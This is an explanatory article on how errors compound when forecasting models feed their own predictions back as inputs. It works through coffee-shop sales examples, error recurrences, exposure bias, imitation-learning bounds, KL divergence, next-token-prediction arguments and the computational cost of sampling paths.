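# Snowballing error in autoregressive multi-step forecasting

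## What does it mean to forecast one step at a time?

A time series is a sequence of values at regular intervals, such as the number of bags of coffee a shop sells each day. Forecasting it means estimating future values from past ones. Many models forecast several days ahead one day at a time. The model forecasts tomorrow's sales, adds that forecast to the record as if it were an observed value, and uses the longer record to forecast the day after. If the forecast for tomorrow is badly wrong, every later forecast is based on a record that contains the wrong number. Snowballing error is the part of a later day's error that comes from feeding forecasts back into the model.

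A model's context is the observed past values it takes as input. The horizon, written H, is the number of future steps to forecast. A shop that orders coffee once a week and has a year of records might use a context of 365 daily totals and a horizon of H = 7. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.

### What a forecast can contain

The simplest output is a point forecast, a single number for each future day. This number is usually an estimate of the mean or the median, depending on how the model was trained. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) points out that a line through seven daily means is smoother than a real week of sales, because averaging removes the day-to-day jumps. The line summarizes each day separately, so it doesn't show a week that could plausibly happen.

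A probabilistic forecast describes the range of outcomes and how likely each is. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes point forecasts and quantiles as summaries of that distribution. A quantile forecast gives values that each day's sales have a stated probability of not exceeding. For example, a 0.9 quantile of 34 bags for Friday means a 90% chance of selling 34 bags or fewer. This quantile describes Friday's marginal distribution, which is the forecast distribution for that step alone. The joint distribution covers all H steps together, including how they depend on one another. A sample path is one complete possible future, here seven daily sales figures, and a large set of paths drawn from the joint distribution can approximate it.

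Suppose, for example, that Saturday and Sunday have the same marginal distribution, with demand for either 10 or 30 bags, each with probability 1/2. The shop has 50 bags and no delivery before Monday. If the weather makes both days busy or both quiet, the shop runs out with probability 1/2. If the two days are independent, it runs out with probability 1/4. If customers who stay away on Saturday come on Sunday instead, total demand is always 40 bags and the shop never runs out. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that, for any continuous marginals over two or more steps, there are different joint distributions that share those marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path.

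Many ordinary decisions depend on such events. To decide how much to order, the shop needs the distribution of total demand over the delivery period. It can get this by adding up each sample path and looking at the spread of the totals. Adding up the seven daily 0.9 quantiles generally does not give the 0.9 quantile of the total. To estimate when stock will run out, the shop finds the first day in each path when cumulative sales exceed the stock. A power company choosing the size of a transformer needs the distribution of the highest load in the period. Suppose each day of a week has a 10% chance of a load above capacity. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one overload is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, but if a heatwave causes overloads on either all seven days or none, it is 10%.

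Other decisions need only the marginal distribution for each day. Staffing for Friday, for example, requires only Friday's distribution. The *expected* total for the week can also be computed from the marginals, because the daily means add up to it however the days depend on each other.

### The chain rule and the sampling loop

Forecasting one step at a time is a way to get at the joint distribution, and it rests on an identity from probability theory, the chain rule:

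$$p(x_1,\dots,x_H \mid \text{past}) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} p(x_h \mid \text{past}, x_1,\dots,x_{h-1})$$

The probability of a whole future is the probability of its first value, times the probability of its second value given the first, and so on. This identity holds for every joint distribution. In the weekend with lasting weather, a busy Saturday has probability 1/2 and a busy Sunday after a busy Saturday has probability 1, so two busy days have probability 1/2, as above.

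Each factor on the right is a forecast of a single step. A model that can forecast one step from any history can therefore generate whole futures by autoregressive sampling:

1. Run the model on the context to get a forecast distribution for the next step.
2. Draw one value at random from that distribution.
3. Append the value to the context.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are H values. They form one sample path.
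5. Return to the original context and start again for the next path.

A one-pass model reads the context once and forecasts all H steps in a single forward pass, usually as a set of quantiles for each step. It doesn't take its own forecasts as input, so errors can't snowball. But this usual output gives only a separate marginal distribution for each step. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that drawing each day separately from its own marginal gives jagged paths, in which a busy Saturday carries no information about Sunday. To get realistic paths, users often run the model in a loop. They draw from the forecast for the first step only, append the draw to the context, and run the model again, which takes many more forward passes.

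The loop may look unsound from the start, since it treats invented sales as real. It is not. **If every one-step conditional distribution were exact, step-by-step sampling would draw from the exact joint distribution.** The probability that the loop produces a given path is the probability of drawing its first value, times that of drawing its second value after the first, and so on. With exact conditionals this product is the right-hand side of the chain rule, and so it equals the true probability of the path. A draw of 30 bags for Saturday is a supposition, and the model then works out what Sunday would look like if it came true. Over many paths, the suppositions occur as often as they should. (The argument covers random draws. A rollout, meaning any forecast that feeds the model's outputs back as inputs, can also feed back the mean or the median, and then the guarantee does not carry over.)

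The errors therefore come from the model's imperfect estimates of the one-step distributions, not from the factorisation. The product of these estimates is still a proper joint distribution, but it is the wrong one. For example, if the model slightly overestimates the chance of a busy Saturday, it then forecasts Sunday from histories with too many busy Saturdays. Some of these histories may also be unlike any in its training data, and its one-step forecasts are likely to be worse there. Whether such errors grow or die out depends on the model and the series.

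### DeepAR and teacher forcing

DeepAR is the standard early example of a neural network that forecasts one step at a time. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) built it at Amazon for problems such as retail demand, where a company has thousands or millions of related series, many of them short. A single recurrent network learns from all of them, reading each series one value at a time and carrying an internal state forward. At each step it takes in the previous value, the state, and known extra facts such as the day of the week, and outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value. For real-valued data, these are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution. For counts such as sales, DeepAR uses a negative binomial distribution, whose variance can exceed its mean.

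DeepAR forecasts by running the loop above. The samples are intended for computing quantiles of the *sum* of values over a future period, the quantity that decides an order. *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2020) uses such sampled paths in planning problems with sequential decisions. At each decision stage, its algorithm draws new paths from DeepAR, given everything observed so far, without retraining the model.

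Training works differently from forecasting. The historical record contains the true value at every step, so the network learns to predict each value from the true values before it and never from its own outputs. This is teacher forcing, a method that *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It is convenient, because every input is known in advance, and it has a sound statistical basis. Taking logarithms turns the product in the chain rule into a sum,

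$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_H \mid \text{past}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(x_h \mid \text{past}, x_1,\dots,x_{h-1}),$$

and DeepAR's training maximises this sum over the historical data. A model that fits each one-step factor to true histories is thereby fitting the joint distribution. What it never gets is practice on a history that contains its own mistakes, and in forecasting it reads such histories from the second step on.

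Salinas and colleagues knew that this mismatch had caused serious problems in language tasks, but they reported no adverse effects in forecasting. They also tried variants of scheduled sampling, a training method that sometimes feeds the model its own draws, but accuracy did not improve significantly and training was slower. These were preliminary experiments with one network design, so they are weak evidence about other models or longer horizons.

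### Patches and foundation models

DeepAR has to be trained on the dataset it will forecast, or on one much like it. Developers pretrain a time series foundation model once on a large and varied collection of series, and it can then forecast a new series by using that series' history as context, with no change to its parameters. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares this to a language model continuing a prompt, but notes that the time series case is harder in some respects because series differ in scale, sampling frequency and seasonal pattern. If the coffee shop has only a few months of sales for a new product, that is too little data to train a network on, but it may be enough context for a foundation model.

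Most of these models take input and produce output in patches, groups of consecutive time steps treated as one unit. If a patch has P steps, a horizon of H steps needs H/P patches, rounded up (Yehya, Pantea and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*). With weekly patches of daily sales, a 28-day horizon takes four patches. A 30-day horizon takes five, and the model discards the surplus days. Output patches can be longer than input patches. An early version of TimesFM, Google's foundation model, used input patches of 32 steps and output patches of 128.

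Forecasting in patches can fall between forecasting one step at a time and forecasting the whole horizon at once. A model that predicts 28 days in weekly patches feeds its output back three times, while a day-by-day model does so 27 times. If the output patch is as long as the horizon, the model forecasts in one pass and feeds nothing back. Yehya and colleagues trained both models that produce patch after patch and models that fill in the whole horizon in a single forward pass.

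The form of the output has also changed. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) observe in *t0*, a report on a foundation model of that name, that some earlier models gave the parameters of a distribution and drew sample paths from it, while most now give quantiles at fixed levels. Quantiles are simpler and take less computation, but they are marginal, meaning that each set describes a single step and not how the steps vary together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues classified 53 forecasting models published up to October 2025 and found only 11 whose native output is a set of sample paths. That count is somewhat strict, since it classes DeepAR as giving per-step distributions even though the DeepAR paper draws sample paths from it. Still, a shop that picks a leading foundation model today will probably get excellent daily quantiles but no direct forecast of when its stock will run out. Teacher forcing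 remains in use, and Meyer and colleagues list it as the training method of Toto-2, a recent model that predicts one patch after another.

### Two scores: MASE and CRPS

Most of the evidence on these models uses one of two scores. One is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is for point forecasts. It divides the forecast's average absolute error by the average error that a naive forecast, which repeats the previous value, makes on the past data. Suppose the shop sold 20, 24, 20, 26 and 24 bags on the last five days. The day-to-day changes are 4, 4, 6 and 2, with an average of 4. A model forecasts 25 bags for each of the next two days, and the shop sells 22 and 28. Both errors are 3, so MASE is 3/4 = 0.75. Lower is better, but a value above 1 doesn't always mean the forecast is poor, because the divisor measures errors one step ahead while the forecast may reach much further.

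CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, compares a forecast distribution F for one step with the value y that occurred:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx = \mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than x, the indicator **1** equals 1 when y ≤ x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose the Saturday forecast is 10 or 30 bags with equal probability, and the shop sells 30. A draw is off by 20 half of the time, so the first term is 10. Two draws differ by 20 half of the time, so the second term is half of 10, and CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5 bags. A point forecast of 20 bags would score 10, because the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. As before, lower is better.

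Benchmarks usually rescale both scores. GIFT-Eval, a widely used collection of 97 forecasting tasks, divides a model's score on each task by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean over the tasks. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier (last Saturday's sales for this Saturday) and scores 1 on this scale. In a snapshot from July 2026, Chen and Wang list DeepAR at 0.853 and the foundation model Chronos-2 at 0.485 on weighted quantile loss, which is closely related to CRPS. This gap can't be used to measure snowballing error, because the two models also differ in architecture and, above all, in how much data they were trained on.

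Neither score measures dependence between steps. CRPS scores each day's marginal distribution separately, even when a benchmark averages it over the whole horizon. All three versions of the coffee weekend would therefore get the same CRPS, although their chances of a stock-out are 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Training with a quantile loss on separate steps does not determine the joint distribution either, as *PathFM* (2026) notes. A model can therefore have the best CRPS on a benchmark and still produce poor paths. The energy score and the variogram score, among others, evaluate whole paths, but foundation models are seldom compared on them.

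## How does an early error change the later steps?

Suppose the right forecast for tomorrow is 20 bags and the coffee shop's model gives 22. The forecast for the day after then starts from a number that is 2 too high. The effect on the second forecast depends on how strongly the model's output responds to its input. If one extra bag in the input adds half a bag to the output, the second forecast will be 1 bag higher than it would have been with the correct input. It will also include any error the model would have made from the correct input.

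### The error recurrence

Leave randomness aside for now. Let g be the true rule that turns one value of the series into the next, and let f be the model's approximation to it. The true value at step h is $x_h$, the forecast is $\hat x_h$, and the error is $e_h=\hat x_h-x_h$. One step later,

$$e_{h+1}=\bigl[f(\hat x_h)-f(x_h)\bigr]+\bigl[f(x_h)-g(x_h)\bigr]\approx f'(x_h)\,e_h+\varepsilon_{h+1}.$$

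Part of the error at each step is the new one-step error, ε, which the model would make even with a correct input. The rest is snowballing error, which comes from the error $e_h$ already in the input. While $e_h$ is small, the snowballing error is roughly $e_h$ times the slope of f, which is the model's sensitivity to its input.

Cai and Lin (2026) derive the same relation for weather models in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*. A weather state contains many numbers, so the slope becomes a Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. A model that reads several past values also needs a matrix. They split the model's Jacobian into the Jacobian of the true dynamics and the Jacobian of the model's error. An error can therefore spread because the weather is sensitive to its starting point, or because the model's mistake changes with the input.

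If the sensitivity is a constant a and the last observed value is correct, applying the recurrence over and over gives

$$e_H=\varepsilon_H+a\,\varepsilon_{H-1}+a^2\varepsilon_{H-2}+\dots+a^{H-1}\varepsilon_1.$$

Every one-step error gets multiplied by a once for each step that follows it. After 20 steps the results are very different:

| Sensitivity a | What remains at step 20 of an error of 1 at step 1 | Error at step 20 if every step adds an error of 1 |
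|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57.3 |

In a model where each step multiplies the previous error by a and adds a new one-step error, the effect of an early error depends on a. When a is between −1 and 1, old errors shrink toward zero, and a constant one-step error ε leads to a total that settles at ε/(1 − a). When a is 1, errors add up. Over H steps, the total grows in proportion to H if the errors all have the same sign, but only like √H if their signs are random and independent, because many of them cancel. When a is above 1, old errors grow exponentially.

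The sensitivity varies from step to step, and the product of these sensitivities determines how much an early error grows or shrinks. An error can grow over a few sensitive steps and still shrink away later. Cai and Lin note that in chaotic systems such as the weather, these products are typically greater than 1. But the approximation only holds for small errors, and in a series with natural limits, the error eventually has to level off.

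Baron and colleagues used a time series foundation model to sample paths step by step for a series with a nearly straight upward trend. The paths often broke the trend, and some grew exponentially, as they would if the sensitivity were above 1. They attribute this to early biases that amplify later ones, but a few plotted paths can't show how common it is. Errors in the estimated parameters spread in a similar way. Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that repeating a one-step model multiplies its estimation variance by a factor that depends on a Jacobian.

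### Uncertainty that grows without any mistake

Forecasts get worse with the horizon even when the model is perfect, because more random things can happen in ten days than in one. Take a series that follows

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1. A forecaster who knows a exactly still faces a variance of

$$1+a^2+\dots+a^{2(H-1)}=\frac{1-a^{2H}}{1-a^2}$$

at step H. For a = 0.9 this is 1 at the first step, 4.6 at step 10 and 5.2 at step 20. So a plot in which errors rise with the horizon is not evidence of snowballing. The right comparison is with the best possible forecast for the same step.

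Snowballing error is a fault in the distribution of sample paths. A single path that turns out wrong is not evidence of it, since even a perfect model samples some paths that don't match what happens.

### A worked example

Now suppose the true coefficient is 0.9 but the model uses 0.95, with the correct noise variance. The last observed value is 10, which could represent sales 10 bags above the usual level. After h steps, the true mean is 10 × 0.9^h and the model's mean is 10 × 0.95^h.

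| Step | True mean | Model's mean | Error of the mean | True variance | Model's variance | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 5.90 | 7.74 | 1.83 | 3.43 | 4.12 | 20% |
| 10 | 3.49 | 5.99 | 2.50 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 42% |
| 20 | 1.22 | 3.58 | 2.37 | 5.19 | 8.94 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 5.26 | 10.20 | 94% |

In the recurrence, the error of the mean at each step is 0.95 times the previous error plus 0.05 times the previous true mean. At step 2 that is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 9 = 0.925. At step 10 the error is 2.50, of which 0.19 is new and 2.31 is fed back from step 9. The error peaks at about 2.6 at step 13 and then shrinks, because the predicted and true means both approach zero.

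The error in the variance does not shrink. The model adds the right amount of noise at every step, but the effect of old noise fades too slowly, and in the long run the model's variance is about 95% too large. At step 20, the true 0.9 quantile is 4.1 bags above the usual level, while the model's is 7.4 bags above it. A shop that stocks to the model's quantile would order too much. If the two coefficients were swapped, so that the true value was 0.95 and the model's was 0.9, the model's variance at step 20 would be 42% too small, and the shop would run out more often than it planned.

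At step 20, slightly more than half of the mean squared error of the model's point forecast comes from the wrong mean (5.61), and the rest comes from unavoidable noise (5.19). An ordinary one-step test would hardly show the problem, because on a typical stretch of this series the wrong coefficient raises the one-step mean squared error by only about 1.3%.

Compare this with a series whose true coefficient is 1.00, fitted as 1.02. The last value is again 10. The coefficient is closer to the truth than before, and the first error is smaller, 0.2 instead of 0.5. But the true mean stays at 10 while the model's mean grows by 2% per step. The error is 2.2 at step 10, 4.9 at step 20, 16.9 at step 50 and 62 at step 100. From step 12 on, it is larger than in the first example. **A small one-step error is therefore no guarantee of a small error later: what matters is whether the series and the model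 pull a path back.**

### Exposure bias

In the recurrence, ε is the model's error on correct inputs, which are the only kind it gets under teacher forcing. The same sum can be split differently, to separate out the model's error on the inputs it really receives in a rollout:

$$e_{h+1}=\bigl[g(\hat x_h)-g(x_h)\bigr]+\bigl[f(\hat x_h)-g(\hat x_h)\bigr].$$

After an early error, the model forecasts the next step from a wrong value. The error in that forecast is the sum of two terms. The first is how much the true rule's output changes when its input is the wrong value instead of the true one. The second is the model's one-step error at the wrong value. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on true histories and forecasting from the model's own outputs. It does harm when the second term is larger for fed-back values than for observed ones.

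Suppose the shop never sold more than 40 bags a day in the training period. Within that range the model has learned the true rule, a coefficient of 0.9, so it would pass any one-step test there. Above 40 it had no training data, and it happens to multiply by 1.1. A single unlucky draw of 45 bags can then make the forecast keep growing, with a mean of 49.5 on the next day and 54.5 on the day after. Under the true rule, the means would have fallen to 40.5 and then 36.5.

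Cai and Lin looked for such a shift in a version of Aurora, Microsoft's pretrained weather model, they had adapted to the region around Taiwan. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal features to tell one-step forecasts from real weather states. It was right almost 100% of the time, although the maps look the same to the eye. The distance between the feature distributions of forecast and real states rose from 0.007 at 6 hours to 1.105 at 168 hours. Cai and Lin conclude that errors move the inputs away from the training data and the unfamiliar inputs cause larger errors, creating a feedback loop.

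The classifier result shows that fed-back inputs differ from real ones after a single step, but not that the difference does any harm. Training on absolute error tends to produce smooth forecasts, and a classifier might detect them by their smoothness alone. A comparison with a model that predicts the target time in one pass gives more direct evidence, since that model's error grew much more slowly than the rollout's. However, this gap mixes several effects, because predicting far ahead in one pass is a different task from predicting a short step.

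Exposure bias makes snowballing worse but is not necessary for it. In the worked example, the model has the same wrong coefficient everywhere, so there is no unfamiliar region, but the error still snowballs.

### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

The best-known theorem on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Like a forecasting model in a rollout, the program influences its own later inputs. For example, a self-driving car that drifts towards the verge gets camera images that the expert driver never recorded. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on the damage from such errors, and this bound grows with the square of the horizon.

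Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the *expert* encounters, the program departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε. Then over H steps

$$\text{program's total cost}\;\le\;\text{expert's total cost}+H^2\varepsilon.$$

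The theorem assumes nothing about how the program behaves elsewhere, so the bound must cover the worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the bound grows with the square of H, the number of steps. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the program errs at every step from then on, it makes H − t + 1 errors in total. The first mistake can therefore come at any of H steps, and each possibility can lead to up to H errors.

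With a per-step error rate ε of 1% and a horizon of 28 steps, a program that never recovers from a mistake gets 3.7 steps wrong on average. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.28. Doubling the horizon to 56 steps raises the average for the program that never recovers to 13.4, which is 3.6 times as many.

The bound is tight in the sense that mistakes do accumulate this fast in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in sequence prediction, where the expected number of mistakes grows like H²ε when ε is small. Its formula matches a yes-or-no sequence in which one mistake reverses every later answer until another mistake reverses them back.

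Errors accumulate more slowly in other problems. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost, including its later effects, the excess cost is at most uHε. This bound is linear in H when u is constant, as it is when the expert could recover within a few steps. But ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the program itself encounters, so their training method, DAgger, collects the expert's answers in those situations. In forecasting, the counterpart of u is the sum 1 + a + a² + …, or 1/(1 − a). With a sensitivity of 0.9, an error of 1 bag causes at most 10 bags of error in total, however long the horizon.

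Applying the theorem to a series of real numbers requires measuring the per-step error ε as a distance between the forecast distribution and the true one. If ε counted every mismatch, it would be 1, because a forecast of 20.3 bags practically never equals the value that occurs, and the bound would be useless. Even in the theorem's worst case, the total loss grows quadratically, and it can't grow exponentially because the loss at each step is at most 1.

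### The chain rule for divergence

A different way of measuring error gives a more favourable result. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a true distribution P to a model's distribution Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of log P − log Q. It is zero if the two agree, and large if the model gives too little probability to things that happen. As in DeepAR's training, the logarithm turns the chain rule's product into a sum. So, as Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, emphasise,

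$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\text{true }x_1,\dots,x_{h-1}}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(x_h\mid \text{past},x_1,\dots,x_{h-1})\,\|\,Q(x_h\mid \text{past},x_1,\dots,x_{h-1})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The divergence between whole paths exactly equals the sum of the one-step divergences on *true* histories, with no amplification factor and no term for the model's behaviour on its own outputs. Teacher forcing trains on those same histories, so it directly minimises the path divergence. In the worked example with coefficients 0.9 and 0.95, the first step contributes 0.125. The total reaches 0.61 after 10 steps and 0.75 after 20, and later steps add only about 0.007 each.

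By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for any event differs from the true probability by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the path divergence. If each of 28 daily steps has a divergence of 0.0001, the path divergence is 0.0028, and the model's probability of a stock-out in that period is off by at most 3.7 percentage points. If every step has the same divergence, this limit grows in proportion to √H, where H is the number of steps.

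This is consistent with the second example, where the error of the mean grew exponentially. The path divergence over 20 steps there is 0.44, less than in the first example, although the error of the mean is twice as large. KL divergence limits how much probability the model can misplace, but not how far that probability is from where it should be. A small share of runaway paths can therefore shift the mean a long way while hardly changing the chance of a stock-out.

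Errors in step-by-step forecasting grow exponentially only when the product of the steps' sensitivities to earlier error keeps growing and the error measure has no upper limit. If the series brings nearby paths back together, errors die out. If the loss at each step is bounded, the total loss grows at most quadratically with the number of steps, and the path divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step.

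*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies programs that learn to copy an expert from limited data by maximising log-likelihood, as DeepAR's training does. The loss from imperfect copying doesn't depend on the horizon if some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly, all steps share the same parameters, and the total reward has a fixed range. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer horizons did not make the copies worse.

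Real models are never exactly right, and the effect of H then depends on how error is measured. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no parameter setting fits the truth, the quality of generated sequences can get worse as H grows. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, which has an upper limit, unlike KL divergence. Xu and colleagues use KL divergence and find no such effect. The trained model's error stays within a constant factor of the best available model's. The part of the error due to limited data still grows in proportion to H.

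*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of error that does not come from feedback, because the steps within each series are independent and no early error can influence a later one. One parameter has to fit both a common kind of series and a rare kind, which occurs with probability 1/H. The log-likelihood penalty for fitting the rare kind badly adds up over H steps until it outweighs the penalty for the common kind, so the best fit favors the rare kind at the expense of the common one. The error is then about H times larger than necessary, even with unlimited data. Errors that grow with the length of the forecast are therefore not proof of snowballing, and Jiang and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice.

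### The argument that long sequences must fail

The claim of exponential decay is most familiar from language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability e of making a correct continuation impossible, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 1%, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. LeCun still called such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

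Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state the argument precisely in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. If there is one correct answer, and the model errs at each step with probability about ε *given that every earlier step was correct*, then the probability of reproducing the whole n-step answer is about (1 − ε)^n. This follows from the chain rule, so the errors don't need to be independent. The formula does assume that the error rate stays the same as the text gets longer, and that nothing later can repair a mistake.

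Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but treats its assumptions as something to test by experiment. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that one of them, the independence of errors, is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

*Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice it and correct it. The probability of being wrong then rises and later falls, which the formula doesn't allow.

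Another reply is that errors are unevenly spread. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, so that k key tokens and n − k others give

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Using separate error rates for key tokens and other tokens makes little difference at any one length if the average rate stays the same. With 10 key tokens in 100, and error rates of 9% for key tokens and 0.1% for the rest, the probability of an error-free text is 36%, compared with 37% at a uniform rate with the same average. The distinction matters only if key tokens become rarer as texts get longer. With 20 key tokens in 1,000, the probability is 5.7%, compared with 0.005% at the same uniform rate. The probability still eventually falls exponentially with length unless the other tokens are error-free or the model can recover from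 errors.

An early error can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error in the context raises the error rate, so a base rate q becomes q(1 + c)^(t−1) at step t. With q = 1% and c = 0.1, the rate at step 20 is 6.1%. The paper presents this model as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

The (1 − e)^n argument is weak for time series because it depends on a sharp line between correct and incorrect. If a sampled path has 21 bags on Saturday and the shop sells 20, the path is still a plausible future. Even a perfect model has practically no chance of matching a real-valued outcome exactly at the first step, let alone at every step. Forecasts also routinely recover from errors, because an error shrinks on its own in any series that tends to return to its usual level.

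### Failures that begin in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main point is that the snowballing argument assumes training has produced a good one-step model, but teacher forcing can fail to produce one. They demonstrate this with a small puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central node. The model gets the start, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of all the connections, and it has to write the path to the goal.

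During training, the model always receives the true path so far as input. From the second node on, it can find the next node by looking up the only connection that leads onward, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. Only the choice of the first node requires planning. Since the model can predict the rest of the path with the cheat, those nodes don't help it learn to plan, and it never learns to choose the first node.

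The models fitted 200,000 training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same kind they did no better than guessing which path to take, getting about 50% right with two paths and 20% with five. When the same models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, where every step is a simple lookup, almost all of them got nearly every puzzle right.

The decisive error in this failure comes at the first step, so the failure is not snowballing. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested for snowballing separately by giving a model the correct first node and letting it continue alone. Accuracy hardly fell, even on paths of length 40. Baron and colleagues cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper for the idea of snowballing error, but the paper's experiment showed very little of it.

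The distinction also applies to forecasting, where a bad rollout may come from feedback or from a poor one-step model. Feeding the model observed values instead of its own outputs helps to tell the two apart. If the errors stay large, feedback is not the main problem. For snowballing in text, Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest checking the output and backtracking after a mistake. This is harder in forecasting because, unlike a proposed path through a puzzle, a sampled value for Saturday cannot be checked until Saturday.

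The mechanism of the training failure applies only partly to forecasting. The cheat has a counterpart. An hourly temperature, for example, is usually close to the one before it, so a model can score well by copying its latest input and learn little about the daily cycle. But the first node is unlearnable because an earlier choice depends on a later goal, and most series have no such dependence. Exceptions include sales data in which customers put off buying because they know a sale is coming.

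The two kinds of failure are also harder to separate in a series than in the puzzle. In the worked example, training would have done little to correct a coefficient of 0.95, because the error reduces one-step accuracy by only 1.3%. Feedback then made the variance 72% too large.

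## What does sampling many paths cost, and can cheaper feedback replace it?

To estimate its chance of running out of stock, the coffee shop needs many sample paths, and a model that forecasts one step at a time has to run once for every step of every path. Baron and colleagues estimate that sampling N paths over H steps takes on the order of N × H forward passes.

Suppose a retailer wants 100 sample paths of hourly sales over the next 48 hours for each of 1,000 products. A model that forecasts one hour at a time needs 1,000 × 100 × 48 = 4.8 million passes. If it forecasts in patches of 16 hours, each path needs 3 passes instead of 48, and the total falls to 300,000. A model that forecasts all 48 hours at once needs one pass per product, or 1,000 in total.

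*Chronos-2* (2026) reports that its foundation model, also called Chronos-2, takes less than 1 second on average to forecast 100 series on a single A10G graphics processor. At 100 passes a second, 1,000 passes take 10 seconds, 300,000 take 50 minutes and 4.8 million take more than 13 hours. These times are rough, because software can speed up repeated passes.

The total number of passes determines the amount of computation, but the waiting time also depends on how many passes must run one after another. A processor can run many paths side by side because they don't depend on each other, but it must run the steps within a path in order because each one needs the value drawn at the step before. With enough processors, the retailer would wait for 48 sequential passes when forecasting hour by hour, 3 with patches of 16, and 1 with a one-pass model. A grid operator that needs one forecast within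 a second cares mostly about the number of sequential passes, while a retailer that forecasts a million products overnight cares more about the total.

### Caching and speculative decoding

All 100 paths for a product start from the same context, so the model can run the first pass once and draw all 100 first patches from its output. With patches of 16, each product then needs 201 passes (1 + 100 × 2) instead of 300. When the model forecasts hour by hour, sharing the first pass saves only about 2%.

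Caching reduces the computation needed for later passes. Most foundation models are transformers, which compute vectors called keys and values for each patch and use them when processing other patches. In a causal transformer, each patch draws only on earlier ones, so the vectors for the context stay the same as the path grows. The model can store them and process only the new patch. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Salesforce's foundation model with a context of about 10,000 steps. Caching made a 1,000-step forecast up to 4 times faster and a 10,000-step forecast 17 times faster.

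Some transformers let every context value draw on every other value. Appending a forecast then changes the vectors for the whole context, and the model has to compute them again. Hassan, Loka and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models*, avoid this by encoding the context once and keeping the sampled values in a separate buffer. New values draw on the context and on earlier samples, but the context never draws on them. For a context of T values, N paths and H steps, the attention cost falls from the order of

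$$N\,H\,(T+H)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad T^2+N\,(TH+H^2).$$

With T = 512, H = 48 and N = 100, the first expression is about 500 times the second. Hassan and colleagues measured smaller speed-ups, of up to 20 times, in tests that included recordings of brain activity. The formulas count only the model's attention operations. The method also requires training the model to use the buffer.

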